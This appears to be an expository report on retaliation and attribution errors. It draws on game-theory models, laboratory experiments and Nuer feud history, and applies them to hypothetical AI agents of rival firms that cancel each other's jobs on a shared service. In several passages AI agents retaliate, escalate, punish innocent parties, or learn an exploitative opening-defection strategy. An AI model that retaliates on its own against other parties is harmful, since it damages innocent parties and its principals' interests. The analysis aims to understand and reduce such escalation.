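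Retaliating against a guilty suspect gives the defender a benefit of y, which is less than 1. Retaliating against an innocent suspect gives it y − 1, which is a loss. If β is the probability that the suspect is guilty, the expected benefit of retaliating is y − (1 − β), which is positive when β is greater than 1 − y. In the stock-count example, β is 0.56, so retaliation is justified only if y is above 0.44.

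A potential attacker compares its gain from attacking with how much the attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence, because a potential attacker that may suffer retaliation even when nobody has attacked has less reason to hold back.

The paper's main finding is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose the third party in the stock-count example becomes more active, so that the starting probability of framing rises to 0.15 and that of an accident falls to 0.75. Given the same log entries, the probability that the shipping firm's agent is guilty is now 45 percent instead of 56. If the retailer's agent needs to be at least 50 percent sure, it stops retaliating on this evidence, and the shipping firm's agent can cancel jobs at less risk.

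Attackers can exploit this. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier hacking. In the model, attackers are more likely to imitate a party that is aggressive, or whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. Attackers therefore have more reason to impersonate an agent that is known for retaliating.

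A defender also can't safely ignore the less aggressive suspects. If it blamed every attack on the most notorious suspect, the others could attack freely.

### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better evidence always makes retaliation more accurate if the attackers' behaviour stays the same. But attackers who know what the defender can detect will adjust, and Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in evidence then lead to more attacks.

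In one of their hypothetical examples, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. It detects two thirds of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli. Under these conditions, Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent.

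Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. An attack that looked Saudi used to be certainly Saudi, but now the probability is only 38 percent, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. This lowers the probability from 76 to 62 percent that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

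More precise identification can also backfire, even with only one suspect. Suppose the United States is willing to retaliate for attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only some North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, the United States has more reason to suspect a false alarm and becomes less willing to retaliate. With the paper's numbers, North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25 to 33 percent.

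Other improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks when the defender can also identify the attacker. But the defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it can't trace, because an untraceable attack makes the evidence against everyone else less clear.

The defender can often do better still by committing to a rule in advance. In another of the paper's examples, a defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is weak or strong. With a commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. The paper shows that the best commitment always reduces attacks or leaves them unchanged, but doesn't always require more retaliation. A principal could write such a rule into its agent's instructions, though the rule would deter others only if they knew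 about it and believed the agent would follow it.

These results concern deterrence rather than spirals, because nobody in the model can retaliate against the defender. The paper's conclusion considers what might happen if retaliation were possible. If A wrongly retaliates against C for an attack by B, C may strike back at A and spread the conflict. But C may do nothing if it can't tell who attacked it, and its uncertainty could then limit the damage from A's mistake.

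### How a misread signal starts a conflict, and how the conflict ends

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates uncertainty about what an adversary did from uncertainty about what the adversary saw, which the paper calls misunderstanding.

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models a spiral of conflict between two groups that take turns to act. Each group is either normal or hostile, and neither knows the other's type. A hostile group always acts aggressively, while a normal group prefers to match the behavior it expects from the other group, whether peaceful or aggressive. On each turn, a new member acts for the group and sees only a signal of the other group's last action. The signal sometimes makes a peaceful action look aggressive, but it never makes an aggressive action look peaceful.

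A single misreading is enough to start a conflict between two normal groups. Group B misreads a peaceful action by group A and responds aggressively. A's next member sees real aggression, doesn't know that B was responding to anything, and responds in kind.

The conflict ends because aggression gradually becomes weaker evidence of hostility. Let h be the starting probability that the other group is hostile, and m the chance that a peaceful action looks aggressive. A member who sees aggression after t turns knows that either the other group is hostile, or both groups are normal and at least one of the t signals was misleading. The chance of at least one misleading signal is 1 − (1−m)^t, so the probability that the other group is hostile is

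h / [h + (1−h)(1 − (1−m)^t)].

With h at 10 percent and m at 5 percent, it falls as follows.

| Turns since the start | Probability that an aggressive-looking group is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 20 | 15% |
| No limit | 10% |

After many turns, a misreading has almost certainly happened, so even two normal groups would be fighting. Aggression is then no longer evidence about whether the other group is hostile, and the estimated probability of hostility returns to its starting value. If a normal group is willing to risk peace when that probability is 25 percent or less, it makes a peaceful move on turn 8 whatever it has seen. Another normal group will respond peacefully unless it misreads the move. The count then starts again, and conflict eventually breaks out again.

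Making misreadings rarer helps only a little. If m falls from 5 to 0.5 percent and the 25 percent threshold stays the same, conflicts start less often, but aggression remains convincing evidence of hostility for longer, and the fresh start doesn't come until turn 81. Normal groups see apparent aggression on about 18 percent of turns, compared with 20 percent before. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the loss from conflict doesn't disappear as m approaches zero unless the starting probability of hostility also approaches zero.

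The fresh start depends on each side allowing for mistakes. An agent that assumes signals are never wrong sets m to zero, so the formula gives 100 percent after any apparent aggression, however long the conflict has lasted. An agent that counts each new retaliation as independent proof of hostility would also be wrong, because the other side may only be responding.

The conflict in the model also depends on short memories. If a group learned that the fighting began when the other side misread its action, it would know that the other side's aggression was not evidence of hostile intentions, and it would return to peace at once. AI agents could therefore do better than the groups in the model if they kept a record of the whole dispute, and worse if each new agent inherited only the latest grievance. The main result still holds under some changes in what members know. If they don't know how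 much time has passed, they restart peace at random, and if they can see several past signals, they still restart it from time to time.

The model requires that normal groups prefer peace when they expect peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if these groups could always gain by attacking, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium would be permanent conflict. The model is therefore a better fit for two agents that would lock each other out only in self-defence than for two that gain capacity by cancelling each other's jobs.

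### Restraint or firmness after an ambiguous harm

Political scientists have long argued over whether a state should respond to a possible provocation with reassurance or threats. Robert Jervis set out the two positions in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral view, both sides mainly want security but overestimate each other's hostility, so threats meant as deterrence frighten the other side into further aggression. In the deterrence view, an aggressor underestimates the other side's willingness to fight, so concessions encourage the aggressor.

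After an ambiguous harm, the spiral view favours asking for an explanation and holding back, while the deterrence view favours a prompt and visible response. According to a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare, often one approach works and the other makes matters worse.

History supports both concerns. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) says that states have gone to war after overestimating hostility and after underestimating it. Those who wanted to appease Hitler misread him completely. British officials disagreed about Germany's intentions before the First World War, and Jervis says we still can't be sure that the view that guided British policy was correct. An agent with only part of a log shouldn't expect to be certain about a rival's motives when historians can't settle this question with the records open to them.

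Jervis also notes that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misjudged its motives, though they may instead have misjudged its situation. An agent whose job has just disappeared can guard against this mistake by checking whether the other agent was facing a full disk, a deadline or a faulty instruction.

More rational decision-makers might not avoid spirals, even though explanations of spirals often appeal to psychological bias. In the arms race model in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997), a state's military build-up can rationally make others more afraid of it, without any bias. The model also identifies conditions in which states that only want security can hold back to reduce those fears.

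Suppose an agent loses 4 points to further attacks if it shows restraint towards a hostile rival, 6 points to a needless conflict if it is firm towards a peaceful one, and nothing if it responds correctly. Firmness is then better only if the rival is hostile with a probability above 60 percent. Supporters of the spiral view think hostility is less likely, or needless conflict more harmful, than supporters of deterrence do. Generosity is a compromise between the two views, since a generous agent leaves some harms unpunished without promising to ignore any particular one.

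This probability differs from the probability of guilt. The network records might establish with 95 percent certainty that the shipping firm's agent cancelled the stock count, but leave open whether it did so on purpose.

### Third parties who provoke a conflict

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) shows how an extremist can set two sides against each other even when everybody knows who the extremist is and what it wants.

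In their model, two players each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. A player's net gain from choosing the hawkish action is

μ − c + (d − μ)p,

where μ is the benefit of being hawkish towards a dove, c is the player's own cost of being hawkish, d is the harm from being dovish towards a hawk, and p is the probability that the other player will be hawkish. Each player's cost is private. If μ is 1, c is 2 and d is 3, the gain is 2p − 1, so the player becomes hawkish only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be. A public provocation that raises p from 40 to 60 percent is therefore enough to change its choice.

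The extremist in the model has inside knowledge of player A and wants A to be hawkish. It provokes only when A is a moderate that would otherwise be dovish but will turn hawkish out of fear. B understands this, so it responds to the provocation by becoming hawkish, which confirms A's fear. The provocation is a message that does no direct damage, and it works because each player expects the other to react to it.

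When no provocation comes, B infers that A isn't one of these fearful moderates, and the remaining possibilities also make B more inclined to be hawkish than if the extremist didn't exist. Both players would be better off without the extremist.

Baliga and Sjöström apply this to India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament while Pakistan's president was trying to suppress militant groups. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Each government had reason to take a hard line because it correctly expected the other to take one.

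The two sides could agree to ignore provocations, but they might not trust each other to keep the agreement, and a player that doesn't react may look weak. The result also depends on d being larger than μ, which gives each player more reason to be hawkish when the other is. If μ is larger, a player backs down when it expects a fight, and a hawkish extremist can't manipulate them in this way.

For AI agents, the provocation could be a forged cancellation. Proving the forgery to the retailer's agent would not be enough if that agent still expected the shipping firm's agent to strike. Each agent would need to know about the forgery and know that the other knew. In an earlier model, Baliga and Sjöström found that direct messages between the two players can help them settle on peace if they are moderate.

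### When blaming the culprit achieves nothing

In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Axelrod and colleagues (2017) also consider whether a response would hurt the attacker. In their "blame game", an attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame, which can mean a public accusation or a counterattack. The victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

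If the victim doesn't know, it should blame the attacker when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C).

Here g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and n is the loss from doing nothing. If g is 2, C is 6 and n is 1, the threshold is 62.5 percent. If public criticism of inaction raises n to 4, the threshold drops to 25 percent, although the evidence is the same. An agent whose principal demands a response to every failed job would be under similar pressure to act on weak evidence.

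A victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable should tolerate the attack unless doing nothing would be worse than blaming the attacker. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to retaliate.

A disposable AI agent may be invulnerable in this sense, in which case retaliating against it would be pointless no matter how good the evidence is. A claim against the agent's principal makes more sense, if someone can identify the principal.

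The game also shows how an accident or a third party can break a peace. If the victim suspects the wrong party and has reason to blame it, that party becomes a victim in turn and faces the same choice. Edwards and colleagues suggest that peace would be more stable if both sides could attribute attacks well, because a side with poor attribution is an easy target and may decide to attack first. They are more optimistic about better attribution than Baliga and colleagues are, but the blame game has only one suspect, so other attackers can't hide behind it.

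### How much evidence to require

The models give no single level of proof that suits every agent, because the right level depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The stock-count example shows how the consequences change as an agent requires more proof. The table covers a case where, besides the clues already described, half of the shipping firm's attacks leave a trace that nothing else could leave.

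| Evidence required before retaliating | Chance of retaliation if the shipping firm's agent caused the failure | Chance if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 80% | 6.9% |
| Log entries and network records | 72% | 0.5% |
| Log entries, network records and the trace | 36% | 0% |

Requiring the network records as well as the log entries is a good tradeoff. It cuts wrongful retaliation from about one in 14 failures to about one in 220, while a guilty agent still suffers retaliation 72 percent of the time. Requiring the trace as well removes the few remaining mistakes but lets most attacks go unpunished. If the shipping firm would gain half as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, either of the two lower standards of evidence deters it, but the highest doesn't.

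An agent should look for clues that are common when the suspect is guilty and rare otherwise, and should check that the clues are independent of each other. It should require more evidence when retaliation could start a long conflict, because retaliating against an innocent party would then do more harm. It also needs evidence about intent, and the other side's latest retaliation provides very little of that during a long dispute.

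The harm may continue while an agent waits for evidence. But the agent can often restart its job, move it elsewhere or ask the other agent what happened, none of which requires proof of guilt. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky advise governments to respond aggressively when they have the right information and to accept that they can't deter or answer every attack.

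In the 2020 model, adding a milder weapon to the defender's options can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it where it would otherwise have used the stronger one. Letting agents retaliate mildly on weak evidence and severely on strong evidence could therefore weaken deterrence. A more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence in that model, but the model leaves out counter-retaliation, which is the main danger of giving such a weapon to an agent that may misidentify the culprit.

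## Laboratory experiments with people

The players in the theoretical models follow fixed rules. Experiments show which rules people use, and they have also revealed a cause of escalation that the models leave out.

### Escalation without hostility

Shergill, Bays and colleagues, in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), tested twelve people in pairs. A motor pressed on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two people then took turns pressing on each other's finger, each trying to match the force they had just felt. Neither knew what instructions the other had received. The force grew in all six pairs, by an average of 38 percent a turn. At that rate, it would be about 13 times as strong after eight turns.

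The participants were trying to match each other, but they felt their own pushes as weaker than they were. Twelve other people, tested one at a time, tried to reproduce a force that a motor had applied to their left index finger. When they pressed on the finger with their right hand, they consistently pressed too hard, because people feel a force they produce themselves at about half its strength. When they controlled the motor with a joystick instead, they came much closer. Shergill and colleagues think the brain predicts the sensation a movement will cause and discounts part of it, which makes sensations with an outside cause stand out. The joystick avoids this discount because the hand no longer produces the force directly.

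An AI agent has no sense of touch, and its count of cancelled jobs doesn't depend on who cancelled them. But it could still underestimate the harm it causes, because it usually knows more about the harm it suffers. When the retailer's agent cancels forty jobs, the shipping firm's agent sees the lost jobs, the late deliveries and the complaints. It then cancels the stock count in return and sees only one line confirming the command. If each agent tries to match the harm it suffered, both may do more harm than they suffered.

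Slight restraint would not be enough to stop this escalation. If every response is 38 percent stronger than intended, an agent that aims for 90 percent of the harm it suffered still delivers 124 percent. For the exchange to shrink, two such agents would have to aim for less than 72 percent.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

The participants in the finger experiment had to respond in kind, but people playing a noisy prisoner's dilemma can choose to let a harm go, and they often do. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people play the game for money in a laboratory at Harvard. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After every round, the match had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average.

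In the main sessions, the computer flipped one intended move in eight. It told players when it had flipped their own move but not when it had flipped their partner's, so players couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was intentional. The table gives the results for the last four matches of each session. Leniency is how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often a player who had started to punish went back to cooperating in the next round.

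| Benefit to the partner | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 points | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 points | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 points | 59% | 66% | 32% |

With a benefit of 3 points, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect. With the larger benefits, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, and players do not retaliate after about two thirds of first defections.

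The possibility of error made people more lenient. In sessions with a benefit of 8 points and no errors, players let 42 percent of first defections pass without retaliating. With an error rate of one in sixteen, they let 77 percent pass, and they cooperated 82 percent of the time, about as often as without errors (78 percent). Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

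Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used and how many points each strategy would earn per match against the mix in the session. These are some of the estimates for a benefit of 8 points and an error rate of one in eight.

| Strategy | Share of players | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Defect after two defections in a row (tit-for-two-tats) | 20% | 29.7 |
| Defect twice after two defections in a row | 12% | 29.6 |
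| Defect forever after three rounds in a row with a defection | 11% | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 29.0 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 4% | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 |

Lenient strategies earned the most, but tit-for-tat earned only 2 percent less than the best of them. Players who never cooperated, or who stopped cooperating permanently after one defection, earned much less. The experiment is therefore good evidence against permanent punishment but weak evidence that leniency beats tit-for-tat. The matches were also too short to show how badly tit-for-tat can perform. With one move in eight flipped, two tit-for-tat players would cooperate 67 percent of the time over the first eight rounds, but their cooperation rate would fall to 50 percent in a long match.

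Hardly anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, which the theorists had favoured. When people were lenient, they mostly seemed to count defections and retaliate at the second or third, rather than forgive at random as in the models. A partner who knows this can exploit it. A player who opened with a defection and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than anyone did, but almost nobody tried this. An agent trained to maximise its score might well find that strategy.

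When the benefit was 8 points, 16 percent of participants defected in more than 85 percent of their rounds. These always-defectors earned the least, and because they rarely cooperated, they had little chance to see what cooperation would have earned them. An agent that always retaliates could get stuck in the same way, because its record would be full of hostile responses that it had provoked.

Kindness doesn't seem to explain the leniency. When participants later had a chance to give money to a stranger, those who gave more had been no more lenient in the game. This is mildly encouraging for AI agents because it suggests that an agent can let a first harm go without caring about its rival. Camerer and colleagues replicated the main finding in 2016, with a significant effect in the same direction, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

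### Seeing what the partner meant to do

If people are lenient because they can't tell accidents from attacks, showing them the difference should change how they play. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) ran the same game with one move in eight flipped, but showed each player the partner's intended move as well as the actual one.

| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
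|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing players their partners' intended moves restored cooperation to roughly its level without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players responded to the intended one 82 percent of the time. They also used simpler strategies. About three quarters or more of the cooperative strategies required memory of at most the previous round, compared with 43 percent when intentions were hidden. Players in the earlier experiment probably used longer memories partly to work out what their partners had meant. The sessions with hidden intentions came from that earlier experiment, so the comparison is between groups recruited at different times, but the differences are large.

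With a benefit of 3 points, about 15 percent of players punished accidental defections as if they were intended, even though they could see that they were accidents. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked earning less than their partner, or may have feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. The second reason could also apply to AI agents, in which case proof of an accident wouldn't always prevent a spiral. With a benefit of 8 points, this behaviour disappeared, and about 19 percent of players instead let an intended defection pass if it had accidentally come out as cooperation.

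The wording of the instructions also mattered. In a follow-up with 96 people online, Rand and colleagues described the same random process as either an error or a lottery. People rated a bad outcome as less intentional when they read about an error (2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.3 for a lottery). Similarly, an agent might judge a cancellation as less intentional if the log records "job cancelled by faulty pattern" rather than just "job cancelled".

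The computer in this experiment always reported players' intentions accurately, but an AI agent would have to rely on its rival's own account. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players send a message about the move they intended, and players were free to lie. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating was very profitable and reduced it when cooperating was less profitable. Explanations may therefore help when two agents have a lot to gain from each other and do harm when they have little to gain.

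### When the players see different things

Both players saw the same moves in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, but theory suggests that cooperation is much harder when each player has only a private and unreliable view of what the other did. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) tested this with 206 people at New York University in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Matches had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. One group saw their partner's moves accurately, while the other two saw signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time. In the public group both players saw both signals, and in the private group each saw only the signal about the other player. Average payoffs were the same in all three groups.

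| | Accurate | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds of the last four matches | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Went back to cooperating after defecting and seeing cooperation | 22% | 47% | 35% |

People with private signals cooperated as much as people who saw everything accurately. They made the same choice as their partner 66 percent of the time, somewhat less often than the public group (71 percent) but much more often than if they had chosen independently. They also left more apparent defections unpunished than people with accurate information did. Greater leniency under noisy signals is again one of the main results in Aoyagi and colleagues' 2019 version of the paper.

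About a fifth of the private group seemed to keep a running score of the partner's behaviour. The score starts at 0, rises by 1 after each good signal, falls by 1 after each bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates while the score is 0 or higher. One bad signal from a new partner lowers the score to −1, so the player stops cooperating at once. If a good record has raised the score to 2, the player stops only after three bad signals in a row. After a long run of bad signals, the player starts cooperating again after two good ones.

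A rule like this would be easy to build into an AI agent, and it doesn't require the two sides to agree on what happened. In the laboratory, though, participants saw everyone's real moves and signals after each match, so they could learn how often an apparent defection had been a misreading. The rule might lack this advantage elsewhere, because two firms would have to compare their logs after each dispute for their agents to learn the same thing.

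### Punishing the punisher

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player punishes by withholding cooperation. Other experiments let people pay to reduce someone else's earnings, which is closer to cancelling a rival's jobs out of revenge. Most of them build on the public goods game. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), four people each receive 20 units of money and decide how much to put into a shared project. Each unit contributed pays 0.4 units to every member. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 units. But contributors lose 0.6 of every unit they put in, so each person earns more by contributing nothing.

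Contributions in this game usually fall as people repeat it. In 2000 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that they rise if members can pay to punish each other after seeing what each person contributed. In an experiment with 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, Nikiforakis added a step in which anyone who had been punished could pay to punish the punisher.

| Groups reshuffled every period | Average contribution in the last period |
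|---|---|
| No punishment | 1.8 units |
| Punishment, with a chance to hit back | 3.1 units |
| Punishment only | 9.3 units |

The last figure comes from a single session of twelve people, but Fehr and Gächter found a similar effect with more participants. The chance to retaliate therefore removed most of the benefit of punishment. In the published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), groups with both punishment and counter-punishment earned less than groups with neither.

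Actual retaliation was fairly rare. In the reshuffled groups, people retaliated after about a quarter of the 136 punishments. A little over half of these responses were as severe as the original punishment, and 13 percent were more severe. Cooperation broke down mainly because people who contributed became less willing to punish those who didn't, fearing retaliation. Cooperation on a shared computing service could break down in the same way, without any visible conflict, if agents stop reporting or restricting an agent that takes more than its share because they expect it to retaliate.

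Nikiforakis allowed only one response, and players got new identity numbers every period, so nobody could carry a grudge into the next one. Laurent Denant-Boemont, David Masclet and Charles Noussair allowed longer exchanges in an experiment published in 2007, with up to five rounds of punishment after each contribution. With five unrestricted rounds, people contributed less than with one, and they ended up worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. Participants also punished those who had failed to punish free riders, which raised contributions, but by less than revenge lowered them.

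In 2014, Friedel Bolle, Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo published an experiment on a vendetta game with no shared project. Two players each began with some chance of winning a prize and could take turns reducing the other's chance. About 60 percent of pairs reached the worst possible outcome, and people attacked even when they gained nothing immediately by it. Of the experiments here, this one most resembles the quarrel on the shared queue. Its results suggest that retaliation was low in Nikiforakis's study partly because the rules cut each exchange short.

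Groups may not learn to avoid this even if they have a long time. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings when people can avenge it, even in the long run.

Revenge is partly emotional, which gives some reason to expect less of it from software. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had teams of three make decisions together and studied the messages they wrote to each other. The messages showed that retaliation was mainly emotional. Punishment did little good whether teams or individuals made the decisions. Groups of agents that consult before retaliating may be no more restrained than a single agent.

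But people also retaliate because they think it is right. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) let punishment continue over several stages and asked uninvolved bystanders to judge it. In the first stage, participants and bystanders punished or condemned people who contributed less than the full amount. In later stages, participants retaliated, and the bystanders supported this when the earlier punishment had been harsh. An AI agent that learned from human behaviour could pick up this norm and retaliate without anger.

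### Small stakes, students and anonymity

The participants had little to lose in any of these games. They earned an average of $22 at Harvard, $33 in New York and about £18 at Royal Holloway. Decisions at Harvard took an average of 1.3 seconds. Higher stakes could make retaliation more or less likely. A firm that loses a day of deliveries has more reason to retaliate than a student who loses 2 points, but it also has more to lose if the conflict continues. None of these experiments varied the stakes enough to show which effect is stronger.

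Most participants were students, and each experiment drew on one university. Students at the same university may share an idea of what counts as fair, which would make it easier for them to recognise a proportionate response. Two firms in different industries may not share a standard, so the estimates of how often people forgive could be too high for strangers with less in common.

Anonymity removed most of the reasons people have for settling a quarrel, and some of their reasons for continuing it. Nobody could build a reputation for fairness or revenge that lasted beyond the match, and no relatives or colleagues were watching. This makes the laboratory more like a service full of disposable agents than a feuding village. A more important difference from AI agents is that the participants played with their own winnings, while an agent spends its principal's money. These experiments don't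 show how people retaliate when somebody else pays for it.

The games also gave people very little to investigate. After a defection, participants could cooperate or defect, but they couldn't check for a technical fault such as a full disk or ask for the other side's records. In most of the games, only the partner could have been responsible, so the results show how people respond when they are unsure whether a harm was intended, but show almost nothing about how they respond when they are unsure who caused it.

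### Apologies that cost something

In most of these games, a player who did harm by mistake couldn't say so. Two other experiments tested what happens when people can apologise.

Players can easily abuse an apology if they give up nothing to make it. With the usual payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. If such an apology prevented retaliation, the player could defect, apologise and keep the 2 points. If apologising meant giving up 3 points, the player would lose 1 point overall. A player who defected by accident would still have reason to apologise, because each further round of mutual cooperation brings 2 points more than mutual defection. Requiring players to give up points therefore separates those who want the relationship to continue from those who want to exploit it once more and leave.

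Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe tested this idea in 2009 and found that people judged an apology to be more sincere when the person apologising had borne a cost to make it. In this theory the money needn't go to the victim, since burning it would show the same sincerity. Restitution both shows sincerity and repairs the loss, so either could be the reason a victim stops retaliating after receiving a payment. The difference matters because a wealthy firm can compensate its victims fully and carry on as before, in which case the payment would repair the loss but show very little about the firm's intentions.

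Urs Fischbacher and Verena Utikal published an experiment in 2013 on when victims accept apologies. People who had done harm apologised mostly when they feared punishment and when the victim couldn't easily tell what they had intended. Compared with staying silent, apologising reduced punishment when the intention was unclear but increased it when the harm was clearly deliberate.

This is a problem for attribution errors. The retailer's agent cancelled the forty jobs deliberately, but for a mistaken reason. A bare apology would look to the shipping firm's agent like the kind that increased punishment in the experiment. The retailer's agent would probably do better to send the log that misled it and the record of the full disk, so that the shipping firm's agent could see why the jobs were cancelled.

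## The historical record: how societies ended feuds

Feuding families had more to lose than the students in these experiments, who could leave when the session ended and lost a few dollars at most. The families lost relatives and livestock, and often had to go on living near their enemies. Many also had no police or effective courts, and agents that share a service but answer to different firms are in roughly the same position. The history of feuds shows how people dealt with retaliation when the stakes were high and nobody could order it to stop.

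### How a feud works

In a feud, two groups take revenge on each other for killings or injuries, and each holds the other group responsible for what its members do. One of the fullest descriptions comes from the British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard, who in the 1930s studied the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. *The Nuer* (1940) gives one man's list of what starts fights, which includes a dispute about a cow, a goat eating someone's millet, and borrowing a dance ornament without asking.

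When one Nuer killed another, the victim's kin could take revenge on the killer or on any of his close relatives in the male line. They could not kill his cousins through his mother or his father's sister, because those cousins belonged to other lineages. Nuer took these limits seriously. When the colonial government seized hostages at a cattle camp to make people hand over two prophets, the people there complained mainly that the hostages came from the wrong lineages.

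Group liability gives people a reason to restrain their relatives, and it gives the victim's side someone to hold responsible if the killer has fled. But it harms people who did nothing, and their kin may then want revenge. An agent applies group liability when it responds to one cancelled job by cancelling the jobs of every agent the rival firm runs.

Feuding groups usually keep a score, and a side can stop without shame once the score is level, but agreeing on the score is hard. According to Evans-Pritchard, Nuer very rarely denied having harmed someone. They said that the other side had harmed them first, and a man who took a fellow tribesman's cow saw himself as collecting a debt. Two sides in such a quarrel could agree on every event and still disagree about which one began it, unlike in the theory of errors, where they fight because their records of what happened differ. Complete logs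 would therefore not settle a dispute of this kind between agents.

Honour also kept feuds going. A Nuer who was harmed had no authority to complain to, so his reputation for fighting back was his main protection. Honour in this sense is partly deterrence, and a firm could want its agents to have the same reputation.

### A go-between who could not give orders

The Nuer settled feuds through a leopard-skin chief, who came from one of a few lineages with a sacred connection to the earth. A killer hurried to the chief's home, where the chief cut his arm to let out the dead man's blood, which the Nuer believed had entered the killer. The chief then kept him as a guest. Nobody could shed blood there, so the victim's kin watched for a chance to spear him outside.

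The chief waited some weeks, until the victim's family had held the funeral rites and tempers had cooled. He found out what cattle the killer's family had and whether they would pay, and only then approached the victim's family. They refused at first, because honour required it. If they kept refusing, the chief might threaten to curse them and raise his spear over an ox as if to kill it. One of the dead man's family would then seize the chief's arm and accept the cattle, and the family would say that they had given way only to honour him. Everybody knew in advance what would happen. The chief had no armed followers and did not judge who was right, but he gave the victim's family a way to accept payment without seeming weak.

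Compensation for a killing was, in theory, forty to fifty cattle. After about twenty had been paid, the families held the ceremonies of atonement and the killer's kin could move around fairly safely, though the rest of the payment might take years. Some of the cattle went to the victim's relatives, and some paid for a marriage in the dead man's name so that he would have heirs. If both sides had lost a man, both still paid, perhaps twenty cattle each. The chief often gained nothing, since he had fed the killer for weeks and was expected to contribute a cow to the payment.

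Settlement could be easier if the attacker's side made a gesture before the victim died. When a man speared someone from a nearby village, his people sent the wounded man's village a sheep for sacrifice and the spear itself, so that the people there could treat it with magic. If the man died anyway, his kin usually accepted compensation without much reluctance. Before anyone retaliates, an agent that caused damage could similarly send the other side the exact command that did it.

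The chief was much less successful when the two sides lived far apart. Feuds within a village ended quickly, but in feuds between the largest sections of a tribe, people often didn't pay compensation even though they agreed they should. Two sections of the Gaajok tribe apparently killed so many of each other's members that payments stopped. Even a completed settlement was provisional, because the dead man's relatives promised his ghost that they would one day avenge him properly.

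Evans-Pritchard attended talks between a chief and a victim's family only once, in circumstances he calls unusual, so his account rests mainly on what Nuer told him. Peter Greuel argued in 1971 that leopard-skin chiefs had more power than Evans-Pritchard thought, because a chief with cattle and followers could put pressure on a family that refused to settle. If so, the Nuer are weaker evidence that a mediator can succeed by persuasion alone. In neither account could a chief choose the families' moves for them, as delegation mediators do for players in game theory.

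### Relatives on both sides

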